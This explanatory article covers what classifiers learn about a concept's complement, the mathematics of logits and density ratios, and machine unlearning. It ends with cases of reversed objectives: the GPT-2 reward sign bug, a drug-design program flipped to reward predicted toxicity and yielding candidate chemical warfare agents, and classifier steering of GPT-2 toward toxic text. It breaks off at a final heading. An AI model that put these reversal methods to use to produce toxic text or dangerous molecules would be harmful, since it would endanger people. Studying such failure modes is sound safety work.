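# Why training a classifier on a concept also teaches its negation, and whether learned knowledge can be selectively removed from a neural network

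## What a classifier learns, and what forgetting could mean

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories, and many classifiers are neural networks that learned to do this from labelled examples. Filters for toxic comments are a familiar kind, and the best known is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, has offered free of charge since 2017. A website sends it a short text and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive others out of the conversation. According to Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, publishers can use the score to give commenters feedback, help moderators review comments or let readers hide toxic language. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled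 500 million requests a day at its peak. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service.

Engineers build such a filter by training a network to distinguish many comments that people have marked as toxic from many that people have marked as acceptable. Does the network also learn something about acceptable comments, and could what it has learned help somebody produce the abuse that the filter is meant to catch? After training, a commenter may withdraw consent to the use of her comments, or the owner may want to remove what the network has learned about a certain family of slurs. Can anyone remove that information and leave the rest as it was, without training a new network from scratch?

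### From examples to a score

A neural network takes in text as a list of numbers and performs a long chain of simple arithmetic on it. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers, called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results to the next layer. These intermediate results are called activations, and a unit is one position in a layer that holds one of them. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations differ from comment to comment.

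A network's weights start at random values, and training adjusts them. A training program runs a batch of labelled comments through the network, measures the error, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce that error, makes those small changes, and repeats the process with the next batch. This procedure is called gradient descent. Nobody writes a definition of an insult into the network, so what it learns about insults depends on the labelled examples. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an already trained network, usually with far fewer examples, to adapt it to a new task or change how it behaves.

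*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes training from learning, two words that most people use interchangeably. Training reduces error on a finite set of examples, while learning reduces error on the whole population those examples were drawn from. A filter that classifies every training comment correctly but fails on new ones has been trained but has learned little, which engineers call overfitting.

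The last layer of a toxicity filter produces one raw score, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns a logit z into a value between 0 and 1, so a logit of 0 becomes 0.5, a logit of 3 about 0.95 and a logit of −3 about 0.05. Perspective's scores can't be read as the chance that a comment is toxic, because Jigsaw normalised them against a collection that was half toxic and half not, a mix that Hartmann and colleagues say resembles no real body of text.

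All this is discriminative training, in which the network has to tell categories apart and needs to capture only as much about comments as that task requires. Generative training teaches a network to produce examples. A large language model, for instance, learns to predict the next piece of a text from an enormous quantity of writing, then composes text by making such predictions one after another. Discriminative tools are also used to train and evaluate generative models. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 29 used it to filter training text for language models and 61 used it to evaluate language models, mostly by scoring what they write. What a discriminative tool classifies as "not toxic" can therefore influence generative systems.

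Researchers examine a network's activations to find out what it has learned. In a layer with a thousand units, the activations for one comment are a point in a thousand-dimensional space. If toxic comments tend to lie further along some line through that space than harmless ones do, the vector pointing along that line is a direction for toxicity. To check whether a layer contains information about toxicity, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the rest of the network uses it. To test that, researchers use steering, which means adding the direction to the activations or subtracting it while the network runs, and seeing whether the output changes.

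### What "not toxic" covers

The complement of a concept is everything that lacks it. The complement of toxicity includes thank-you notes, recipes, bus timetables and random strings of letters, and no training set comes close to covering it. The contrast class is the set of negative examples that the network's builders happened to supply for training. The opposite of toxicity is the far end of the same scale, which includes warm and encouraging comments but not bus timetables.

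The boundary of the complement also depends on small choices in how the concept is defined. The published definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions given to the training data's labellers in effect required only one or the other. A rude joke that is unlikely to drive anyone away is therefore non-toxic under the definition but toxic under the instructions. Because the network trained on the labels, it learned a smaller set of non-toxic comments than the published definition describes.

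An experiment at Jigsaw shows that what a classifier learns depends heavily on the contrast class. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) worked with 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Early filters trained on these comments gave high toxicity scores to the sentence "I am a gay man". The word "gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall. The examples included so few harmless uses that training did little to discourage the network from treating the word itself as a sign of abuse. The team added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were harmless, choosing them to restore the balance for the worst-affected identity terms.

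They then tested the filters on 77,000 artificial phrases, half of them toxic, and measured the AUC, the chance that a filter ranks a random toxic phrase above a random harmless one. The average AUC over ten training runs rose from 0.952 to 0.960. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages gave 0.946, so the quantity of extra data cannot explain the gain. On ordinary comments, the AUC barely changed (0.960 before, 0.959 after). These differences are small, and artificial phrases are an easy test. But the toxic examples were the same throughout, so changing the negative examples alone changed what the filter treated as toxic.

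The opposite of a concept is easy to confuse with its complement. The description of *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, a public set of over 100,000 comments, sorts them into toxic and healthy contributions, though a dull factual remark is hardly either. A low toxicity score therefore doesn't show that a comment is kind. Anyone who wants to detect kindness probably needs examples of it, and Conversation AI, a project linked with Jigsaw, has published a separate set of comments annotated for attributes associated with prosocial or antisocial outcomes.

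### Three strengths of one claim

With these distinctions in hand, the claim that training a classifier on a concept also teaches its negation turns out to cover at least three claims, each stronger than the one before:

(a) A rule for the concept is also a rule for its complement.

(b) The network builds internal features of what the concept is not.

(c) Training towards a property makes its opposite easier to produce.

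The claim about rules is a matter of logic and mathematics, so no experiment could confirm or refute it. If a filter flags every comment that scores above 0.5 for toxicity, reversing the comparison so that it flags everything at or below 0.5 turns the same network into a filter for non-toxic comments, with exactly the same mistakes. It is still unclear how useful such a rule is for inputs unlike anything in the contrast class, such as the bus timetable, which also gets a score.

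That claim could be true of a network that contains only detectors for insults and threats, with "not toxic" meaning that all of them are low. The claim about features is stronger. It requires something more, such as a direction that tracks courtesy, or a unit whose activation falls when an insult is present, so that high activation signals that the insult is missing (an encoded absence). Scores alone cannot distinguish these cases, because two networks may compute identical scores in different ways. The evidence has to come from inside the network, through activations, probes and above all interventions such as steering.

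The claim about production concerns what happens when someone later pushes a model towards the opposite of what it was trained for. It applies mainly to generative models, since a filter doesn't generate text. To test it, researchers would train one model towards a property such as politeness, keep a comparable model without that training, and measure how many examples or how strong a push it takes to make each one rude. The comparison is needed because a language model trained on a large part of the internet could already be rude before any politeness training. Making a polite model insult people is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the politeness training contributed.

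Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next. We learn nothing about a network's internal features by reversing a threshold, and a network may well have a feature for courtesy even though rudeness has become no easier to elicit.

### Taking something out again

The demand for removing learned knowledge began with deletion rights, especially Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Researchers often interpret Article 17 as covering models trained on a person's data, though lawyers still dispute this. Copyright claims have added to the demand, as have concerns that language models hold hazardous knowledge, such as knowledge about biological or chemical weapons.

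Removing a training example from a neural network is harder than deleting a database record, which an administrator can find by its address. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that there is no clean way to find one example in a network's weights, because each example contributed small changes to a great many of them. Engineers can instead delete the example from the training data and train a new network. This is reliable as far as it goes, but for today's large models it is often prohibitively expensive. Most research on removal therefore looks for a cheaper way to reach the model that retraining would have produced, and it matters a good deal which retrained model is the target.

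Data removal means making a model match one retrained without a specified forget set. The remaining training data are the retain set. Knowledge removal means making a model match one that never saw any example of the concept or topic at all. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that has trained on a collection of simple shapes and classifies all of them correctly. The forget set consists of two circles and one star. After perfect data removal the model still gets the two circles right, because the retain set contains several other circles from which a retrained model would learn what circles look like. It gets the star wrong, because few other stars remain. After perfect removal of the concept "being a circle or a star", it gets every circle and every star wrong, including those that were never in the forget set, and the other shapes right. (The illustration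 assumes that a model without any such examples would fail on all of them.)

So data removal may change the model very little. The effect depends on memorisation, which researchers measure by comparing how often models predict an example's label when they trained on that example with how often they do when they didn't. A photograph of a cat labelled "chair" scores high, because no model would call it a chair without having trained on that label. A typical circle scores close to zero. If the forget set contains only low-scoring examples, correct data removal leaves the model as it is, while knowledge removal would still require a large change. If one commenter's contributions were deleted from the toxicity filter's training data, the filter would recognise common insults as well as before, since hundreds of other people used them. At most, it would stop recognising a slur that only she used.

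Suppression aims instead to stop a model from expressing knowledge that its weights still hold. This issue seldom came up with classifiers. As Bogen and colleagues observe, removal may flip the answer for a given picture from cat to dog, but the list of possible answers stays the same. A generative model can produce an open-ended range of outputs, and people began to ask that some of them not appear. Removal does not guarantee suppression, or the reverse. A model retrained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman might still draw something very like him by combining what it learned from other data. Filtering a model's output leaves its weights unchanged.

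Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, list techniques that papers on language models have presented as unlearning but that control behaviour instead. Some lower the probability of particular answers. Others scramble the activations for certain topics, replace a fact with a substitute, train the model to reply that it does not know, or filter its inputs and outputs. A refusal does not show how much knowledge each technique leaves in the weights, so this has to be tested by experiment. Their example is a model trained without permission on another company's worked solutions to mathematical problems. If the model later declines to answer those problems but keeps the general skill it gained from the solutions, the data still influences it.

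Researchers disagree about what "machine unlearning" should mean. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term for data removal. They argue that a precisely specified forget set gives an objective target and a definite standard of success, which is the model retrained without that set. A request to forget how to make bombs, by contrast, requires someone to decide whether to remove only step-by-step instructions or a good part of chemistry as well. They call such decisions policy, and they complain that using one term for both tasks lets benchmarks reward models that only withhold knowledge they still have. Triantafillou and colleagues would use "machine unlearning" for knowledge removal and call data removal "untraining". They define training as fitting a finite set of examples and learning as generalizing beyond them, so undoing training concerns that set, while undoing learning should also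 reach beyond it. They also report that confusing the two causes a practical problem, because methods built for data removal fail badly when engineers have identified only some of the corrupted examples in a training set and hope to remove the effect of the others too.

The two camps disagree less than their terms suggest. Both object to using one word for two goals, both judge success against a retrained model, and Yoon and colleagues would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if authors added qualifiers and tied them to explicit guarantees. Plain names such as "data removal" and "knowledge removal" avoid the dispute over terms, but they do not solve the underlying problem that somebody has to decide where a concept ends. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that in practice it may be impossible to list every example of a concept, and that a sample does not determine which concept it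 represents. Three insults from one forum could represent insults in general, slang, or that forum's way of talking, and choosing among these looks much like the policy decision that Yoon and colleagues describe. For general capabilities, such as detecting edges in pictures, there may be no natural set of examples to leave out, and Triantafillou and colleagues exclude these capabilities from their definition.

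## The mathematics of telling one class from another

Generative classifiers, unlike discriminative ones such as the toxicity filter, model each class separately. They calculate how probable a new comment would be under each model and pick the more likely class.

Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, compared a matched pair of simple methods. Naive Bayes is generative and treats the features of an input as independent within each class. Logistic regression is discriminative and adds up weighted features to get a logit, which it converts into a probability. They proved that, given enough data, logistic regression makes no more errors than naive Bayes. But naive Bayes may approach its own, higher error rate with far fewer examples. Under some conditions, the number it needs grows only as the logarithm of the number of features. Their experiments on 15 datasets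 supported this. With plentiful data, then, a classifier can do better by not learning how the members of each class are distributed.

### The ideal logit

Let C be the concept and let not-C stand for the contrast class, not for the whole complement. Write p(x | C) for the density of C at x, which measures how common the input x is among members of C, and p(C) for the share of C in the training data, known as its prior. Bayes' rule gives

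p(C | x) = p(x | C) p(C) / p(x),

and the same holds for not-C. Dividing one equation by the other cancels p(x), and taking logarithms gives

log [p(C | x) / p(not-C | x)] = log [p(x | C) / p(x | not-C)] + log [p(C) / p(not-C)].

The left-hand side is the logit, because solving 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) = p for z gives z = log [p/(1 − p)]. The ideal raw score is therefore the log density ratio plus the log prior odds.

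Training pushes a network towards this score because the usual measure of error, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, rewards the network for reporting the true probabilities. *Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan, 2016) lists it among the proper scoring rules, which are the error measures with this property. A real network only approximates the ideal score, but *NAS-X* (2023), which uses such a classifier inside a larger statistical method, reports a close match in practice as long as the network is flexible enough.

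The prior term matters when the mix of inputs changes. If half the training comments are toxic, the term is zero. If one in a hundred comments is toxic where the filter is used, the term is about −4.6, so a comment's logit of 3 should drop to −1.6, and its probability of being toxic from 0.95 to 0.17. Perspective's scores have this problem because the collection behind them is half toxic.

### Reversing the sign

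Swapping C and not-C inverts both ratios, which changes only the sign of the logit. If f(x) is the ideal logit for C, then −f(x) is the ideal logit for not-C, and obtaining it requires no further data or training.

Many networks have two outputs, one for each class. Call the two logits a and b. The softmax function gives C the probability eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ), which depends only on the difference a − b. Let y be 1 for an example of C and 0 for a negative, and let p be the probability that the network gives to C. The derivative of the error with respect to a is p − y. The derivative with respect to b is (1 − p) − (1 − y), which equals −(p − y), so training pushes the two logits in opposite directions with equal strength. If the network gives an insult a 0.7 probability of being toxic, the two gradients are −0.3 and +0.3.

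Corresponding weights that produce the two logits from the last layer's activations also receive equal and opposite changes. The sum of each pair therefore stays at its random starting value, and the second output contains no knowledge that the first lacks. If the starting values are small, the two sets of weights end up nearly equal and opposite, as they did in a toy network described in a later section.

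### The same concept with different negatives

Suppose each input is a single number x. Members of C follow a bell curve with mean 1 and variance 1, written N(1,1), the negatives follow N(−1,1), and the priors are equal. The constants in the two densities cancel, and the logit is

−(x − 1)²/2 + (x + 1)²/2 = 2x.

At x = 1.5 the logit is 3, so the probability of C is about 0.95. Now keep every example of C and replace the negatives with N(3,1). The logit becomes

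−(x − 1)²/2 + (x − 3)²/2 = 4 − 2x.

The weight on x has gone from +2 to −2 even though C has not changed, so a larger x is now evidence against the concept instead of for it. The table also gives the result for a contrast class drawn half from each set of negatives.

| Input x | Probability of C, negatives N(−1,1) | Probability of C, negatives N(3,1) | Probability of C, both kinds of negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
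| −1 | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

In the bottom row, the classifier with negatives around −1 assigns near certainty to an input of 5 belonging to C, even though only about 3 in 100,000 members of C lie at 5 or beyond. It does so because such an input would be even rarer among those negatives. With negatives on both sides, the classifier accepts only inputs between about −0.34 and 2.34, which roughly matches where C lies. Surrounding a concept with negatives is easy on a line, which has only two directions, but comments can differ from insults in many more.

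So the classifier learns a contrast, not the concept itself. The blog post *Representations and Classifications* illustrates this with pictures. Whiskers and slit-shaped irises help to tell cats from dogs but are nearly useless for telling one breed of cat from another. Similarly, when Dixon and colleagues added harmless Wikipedia passages to their negatives, the word "gay" became less useful for telling the two classes apart, though the effect was milder.

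The same dependence affects the directions that researchers look for inside a trained network. One such direction, the concept activation vector, comes from a linear probe that separates examples of the concept from other inputs. In *Concept activation vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) showed that for one common method the expected vector is the mean activation of the concept examples minus the mean activation of the others. (In the worked example, this gives 1 − (−1) = 2 with one set of other inputs and 1 − 3 = −2 with the other.) They call the choice of the other inputs "rather arbitrary" and say that earlier work largely overlooked it. They also built an attack on an image network that manipulates the vector, changing how strongly the concept appears to influence particular classes. The attack is a deliberate worst case, and they leave the question of how fragile these vectors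 are in ordinary use to later work.

### Learning from positive examples alone

One might try to avoid this dependence by training a network only on C. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes one-class classification as a two-class problem in which all or nearly all the data come from one class. This method suits tasks such as fault detection, where normal examples are plentiful and faults are rare and varied.

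Steinwart, Hush and Scovel showed in *Density Level Detection is Classification* that a common version of this task still contains a comparison. Defining an anomaly as an input from a thinly populated region requires a reference distribution to fix what counts as thin. If h(x) is the density of C relative to the reference, an input is an anomaly when h(x) is at or below a chosen level ρ. Finding the region where h exceeds ρ is equivalent to classifying examples of C against artificial negatives drawn from the reference, with C making up a share 1/(1 + ρ) of the data. For ρ = 1 the shares are equal, and the probability of C is h/(h + 1), which exceeds one half exactly where h exceeds 1.

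If C is again N(1,1) and the reference is spread evenly from −9 to 11, the rule accepts inputs between about −1.04 and 3.04. If the reference is N(−1,1) instead, the rule accepts everything above 0, just as the ordinary classifier did. The reference now plays the role of the contrast class. Even an evenly spread reference is not a neutral choice, because it depends on the units; inputs spread evenly in x are not spread evenly in x³.

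Steinwart and colleagues also tested the idea on 16 months of network traffic from one computer, which gave 11,664 hourly records of 12 features each. At every level of ρ they tried, a support vector machine (an older type of classifier) trained against evenly spread artificial negatives had a lower error than the standard one-class version. But their error measure counts mistakes on the same kind of artificial negatives, so the result doesn't show which method would catch more real intrusions.

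One-class learning is therefore an exception only because it needs no real negatives. A generative classifier comes closer to learning the concept on its own. In the version of naive Bayes that Ng and Jordan used for continuous data, the estimated mean of C comes only from examples of C, so replacing the negatives would leave it at 1. But the two classes share a variance estimate, and the classifier still decides by comparing them.

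### What the ratio leaves out

A feature drops out of the logit if it has the same distribution in both classes and is independent of the other features within each class. Suppose insults and harmless comments are equally likely to arrive on a Monday, whatever else they contain. The factor for the day of the week then appears in both densities and cancels in their ratio. A perfect filter therefore need not encode every fact about insults, such as when people post them.

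A feature that has the same distribution in both classes can still help a classifier tell them apart. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) describes a case with two features. One is the class signal plus noise, and the other is the noise alone. The noise feature predicts the class no better than chance, but subtracting it from the noisy signal recovers the class perfectly. Statisticians call a feature like this a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example, in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so knowing a patient's age can still improve a model's predictions.

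We can extend the worked example with a second feature, x₂, that follows N(0,1) in both classes. If x₂ is uncorrelated with x within each class, the logit stays at 2x. If the correlation is 0.5, the logit becomes about 2.67x − 1.33x₂. The weight on x₂ is negative, although high values of x₂ are equally common in both classes. A negative weight is therefore poor evidence that a network has found a sign of the concept's absence. Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for a range of popular automated explanation methods and found that most of them treat such a feature, called a suppressor, as important.

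The ratio also doesn't contain enough information to generate examples. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) points out that the ratio of two densities does not determine the densities themselves. For example, the logit is 2x for N(1,1) against N(−1,1), for N(2,2) against N(−2,2), and for N(100,100) against N(−100,100). Someone who has only the finished classifier therefore cannot tell whether typical members of C lie near 1, 2 or 100. Searching for the input with the highest score doesn't help, because 2x grows without limit and the search continues past every real example.

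### Adding a generator

The missing information is p(x), the distribution of inputs as a whole, and a generative model can supply it. Suppose a generator produces the same mix of C and not-C that the classifier trained on. Write σ(z) for 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the sigmoid function. By Bayes' rule,

p(x) σ(f(x)) = p(C) p(x | C),

p(x) σ(−f(x)) = p(not-C) p(x | not-C).

These equations let us use a classifier that recognises members of C to produce them as well. We draw inputs from the generator and keep each one with probability σ(f(x)). The inputs we keep are distributed exactly like members of C. If we flip the sign of f(x) and keep each input with probability σ(−f(x)), we get members of the contrast class instead.

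Throwing away whole drafts is wasteful when texts are long. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) instead applies the rule during writing. Its classifier estimates from an unfinished text whether the complete text will have a given attribute, and this estimate adjusts the generator's probabilities for the next piece. For example, a generator might give a harmless word a probability of 0.9 and an insult 0.1, while the classifier puts the chance of a toxic result at 0.05 for the harmless word and 0.95 for the insult. Multiplying each word's probability by its chance of a toxic result and rescaling raises the insult's probability from 0.1 to 0.68. With the same generator and classifier, using the chances of a non-toxic result lowers it from 0.1 to about 0.006.

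Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, changed the activations instead. They used a 345-million-weight version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, and left its weights unchanged. A sentiment classifier with only about a thousand weights read GPT-2's activations. Before generating each new piece of text, the program repeatedly calculated and applied a small change to the stored activations that would raise the classifier's score. It also kept the output close to what GPT-2 would have written anyway, because otherwise the text soon became unrealistic, much as a search for the largest value of 2x continues without limit.

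The same classifier steered GPT-2 towards either positive or negative text. Human judges found the intended sentiment in 19.3% of passages from the unmodified model. When the program generated several passages and used the classifier to help choose the best, the figure was 41.5%. Changing the activations as well raised it to 73.7%. Fluency fell a little, from 3.54 to 3.29 on a five-point scale. The researchers also trained a toxicity classifier on Jigsaw data and followed its gradient downwards. On prompts that others had designed to provoke racist output, the share of toxic passages fell from 63.6% to 4.6%, but results were mixed on short prompts naming ethnic or religious groups. The researchers warn that the same method could be used to generate toxic language, which would only require following the gradient upwards.

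The equations are exact only if the generator produces the same mix of examples the classifier was trained on, which GPT-2 does not. The error can be large. For example, if a generator produces numbers spread evenly between −10 and 10, keeping each with probability σ(2x) gives an average of almost 5, while the average member of C is 1. The method favours anything the generator produces that the classifier scores highly, so a reversed toxicity filter would favour bus timetables as well as friendly comments.

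### From the formula to features and production

A rule for the concept is by construction also a rule for its negation, as long as "negation" means the contrast class. The derivation does not guarantee that the score is sensible for everything else outside the concept.

The mathematics does not show that a network builds internal features for what the concept is not, because networks with and without such features can compute the same score. A standard unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. One network computes 2x by giving such a unit the input x + 10, doubling the output and subtracting 20. Its unit becomes more active as x rises and the concept becomes likelier. Another network gives its unit the input 10 − x, doubles the output and subtracts the result from 20. That unit becomes less active as the concept becomes likelier, so it encodes the concept's absence.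 The two networks give identical scores for every x between −10 and 10, and practically no input from N(1,1) or N(−1,1) lies outside that range.

The equations also do not show that training towards a property makes the opposite easier to produce. In the keep-or-discard procedure, the classifier only selects among inputs the generator could already produce, and an input with probability zero remains impossible whatever its score. The rise from 19.3% to 73.7% shows that this selection has an effect, but GPT-2 could already write scathing sentences. Because the generator's weights stay fixed throughout, the equations do not cover what happens when training changes the generator itself.

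The effect of reversing a classifier's sign also depends on which negative examples it was trained on. Reversing a toxicity filter selects ordinary comments, so somebody who wanted to select abuse could use the filter unreversed. A politeness score trained with insults as negatives would favour insults when reversed, because insults are largely the opposite of polite comments. In the best-known reversals, of a GPT-2 model and of a drug-design program, the score was already attached to a generator when its sign changed.

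## Cases in which a trained objective was reversed

### The GPT-2 sign error

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI tried to train GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful tone. One training run instead produced a model that wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the passage. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes the method and the accident in enough detail to work out what happened.

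Human raters read an excerpt with four possible continuations and picked the most positive and happy one. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices by giving each continuation y a score r(y), with higher scores for those the raters were more likely to pick. The paper's printed formula for this step lacks a minus sign, so minimising it as printed would train the reward model to favour the rejected continuations. GPT-2, which had already had some extra training on books, was then trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that scored well. When the reward model had been trained on 5,000 comparisons, raters preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time.

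Chasing a high score alone ruins the text. In a simpler version of the task, a classifier of Amazon reviews stood in for the raters. Without any further restraint, the model produced strings of words such as "instantly" and "easily", over and over. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for departing from the original model. If ρ(y) is the probability that the original model gives to a continuation and π(y) is its probability under the model in training, the total reward is

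R(y) = r(y) − β log [π(y)/ρ(y)].

The logarithm is large when π often produces text that ρ would almost never produce, and β sets the size of the penalty for this. The average of the logarithm over π's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise.

Then a rewrite of the code introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues remark that this would usually produce incoherent text, but that the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model pursued negative sentiment while keeping to natural language. At face value, two flips give −r + β log(π/ρ), which pays the model for abandoning ordinary writing. The way to maximise that is to put all the probability on a single continuation, typically one that ρ considers nearly impossible,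 and the result is exactly the incoherent text that did not appear. The account makes sense if "the reward" means the total, R. Flipping R reverses both terms, and flipping the penalty once more restores it. On balance, r changed sign and the penalty did not:

R′(y) = −r(y) − β log [π(y)/ρ(y)].

This reading is an inference, but no other combination of signs fits the output. Writer's script for a popular video, *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, attributes the output to a single minus sign, which is correct about the net effect.

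To see why the faulty run produced fluent text, let Z be the sum of ρ(y) exp(−r(y)/β) over all continuations, and define π*(y) = ρ(y) exp(−r(y)/β)/Z. Substituting this into R′ and averaging over what π writes gives

average R′ = β log Z − β KL(π, π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π*. Training therefore pushes the model towards π*, which is the original model with every probability multiplied by exp(−r/β) and then rescaled. With the correct signs, the factor is exp(r/β), as Ziegler and colleagues state. Both results have the same form as the classifier-and-generator formula in the previous section.

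An example with invented numbers and β = 0.3 shows the effect.

| Continuation | Original probability | Score r | After training with correct signs | After training with r reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.799 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.035 |
| Cheerful | 0.2 | 2 | 0.995 | 0.00001 |
| Explicit | 0.001 | −3 | below 10⁻⁹ | 0.965 |
| Gibberish | 10⁻¹² | −3 | below 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁹ |

Explicit text and gibberish have the same score here, so the reversed objective multiplies both their probabilities by about 22,000. But gibberish starts with a probability of one in a trillion, and after rescaling it reaches only one in a billion. If the penalty had been reversed as well, the objective would be 11.3 for a model that always wrote the gibberish and 5.1 for one that always wrote explicit text.

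Raters were instructed to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative and never to pick it, even if its attitude was positive. The reward model therefore scored explicit text below text that was merely gloomy, so reversing the reward for cheerful text favored explicit text over gloomy text. In general, reversing a learned score favors whatever the training data put at the bottom of the scale, which may not be what people would call the opposite.

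Explicit text must have been present in the original model's output, but it may have been very rare. If a kind of text makes up a share p of that output, a model that writes only that kind, in the original proportions, has a KL divergence of −log p from the original. For cheerful text, the researchers adjusted β to reach a divergence of 10, which corresponds to a share of about 1 in 22,000. If the faulty run had a similar target, explicit text could have started at about that share and still taken over completely.

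The accident does not show that training for cheerfulness made explicit text easier to produce. In the published method, reinforcement learning starts from the original model, so the model in the faulty run had apparently never been trained for cheerfulness. The reversed signal was effective because the ratings had taught the reward model which texts people disliked. Testing the Waluigi effect, the hypothesis that training a model towards a property itself makes the opposite property easier to produce, needs a different experiment.

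OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), calls the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep while the model trained and discovered the problem only after the run had finished. They suggest a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any assembly-line worker stop production, so that any rater could halt a run that was going wrong.

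### A drug-design program that rewarded toxicity

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, uses a program that generates new molecules, along with models that predict how each would behave in the body. The program normally rewards predicted activity against a disease and penalises predicted toxicity. To prepare for an invited talk on the misuse of such tools at an arms-control conference in Switzerland, Fabio Urbina and his colleagues reversed the toxicity term so that the program rewarded predicted toxicity. Urbina told Chemistry World that within five minutes of discussing the idea, they realised they only had to reverse one comparison in the code. In under six hours, the program produced about 40,000 candidate molecules that met the team's threshold, including known chemical warfare agents.

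As in the GPT-2 case, only part of the objective changed sign. The program still rewarded biological activity, and the generator still drew on what it had learned from mostly drug-like molecules. But here the reversed model had been trained from the start to predict toxicity, and the company had been using its score with a minus sign. Removing the minus sign made the program favour molecules that the model predicted to be toxic. The case is therefore poor evidence that learning a concept teaches its negation, because the model had learned about toxicity directly rather than through training on safety.

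King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), a news item from a co-author's university, describes the 40,000 molecules as "highly toxic". This overstates the evidence, because the toxicity was only predicted and, as the same item says, nobody made any of the molecules. Urbina expected some false positives, though he thought it a real possibility that at least one candidate was more potent than existing agents. A search for extreme scores also tends to select molecules whose toxicity the model overestimates.

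The team reported that the candidates were well separated from the molecules used to train the toxicity model. Predictions are least reliable for such molecules, for the same reason that the one-number classifier in the previous section was wrongly confident about an input of 5. However, the known warfare agents that the program rediscovered were not in its training data, so the models had learned something real about this kind of toxicity. The team did not assess whether a chemist could make the new candidates. Stańczak and Niazi (2026) warn in *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational methods for designing cancer drugs, that a molecule that meets a model's criteria may be physically impossible or beyond what chemists can synthesize.

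Two outside experts told Chemistry World that they were less impressed, though neither disputed that the reversal was easy. Shahar Avin of the University of Cambridge was more surprised by the drug-discovery community's shock than by the finding. In his view, anyone with a large set of compounds labelled for toxicity should expect to be able to search for more toxic compounds as well as less toxic ones. Jeffrey Kovac, a chemist at the University of Tennessee, pointed out that chemists have long designed new molecules and that existing chemical weapons are already very toxic, so it is unclear whether even deadlier ones would make a qualitative difference.

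### Steering one generator both ways

No one set out to measure how much the score and the generator each contributed in either case. Dathathri and colleagues came closer in the sentiment experiment described in the previous section. Changing GPT-2's activations without choosing among finished passages gave the intended sentiment in 39.6% of passages, almost as many as choosing alone. When the researchers combined the two methods, the share of passages that a second sentiment classifier, trained on different data, labeled with the intended sentiment also rose, from 52.2% to 78.8%. This improvement was smaller than the one human judges found.

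The steering classifier was trained on film reviews, but it also worked on openings such as "The potato". GPT-2 wrote about a much-loved potato recipe when steered in one direction, and wrote that potatoes can ruin the immune system when steered in the other. The classifier was far too small to contain such claims about potatoes, so the content must have come from GPT-2.

Another of their experiments supports this. The researchers steered GPT-2 towards topics by raising the probability of words on a list, and related words that were not on the list also became more likely. In a passage steered towards science, "philosophers" appeared before the first listed word. Judges found 47.8% of the method's passages on topic, compared with 35.7% for a simpler method that changes only the probabilities of the next word and leaves the activations alone.

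Even with the correct sign, their toxicity steering worked less consistently on short prompts that named an ethnic or religious group. The share of toxic passages fell from 10% to 6% for one group and from 12% to 4% for another, but rose from 8% to 10% for a third.

None of this involved further training of GPT-2, and setting the steering strength to zero restores the original model exactly. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a capable generator and a signed score are enough to produce text at either end of a scale. For the same reason, they do not test the claim about production.

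### Keeping a system far from its reverse

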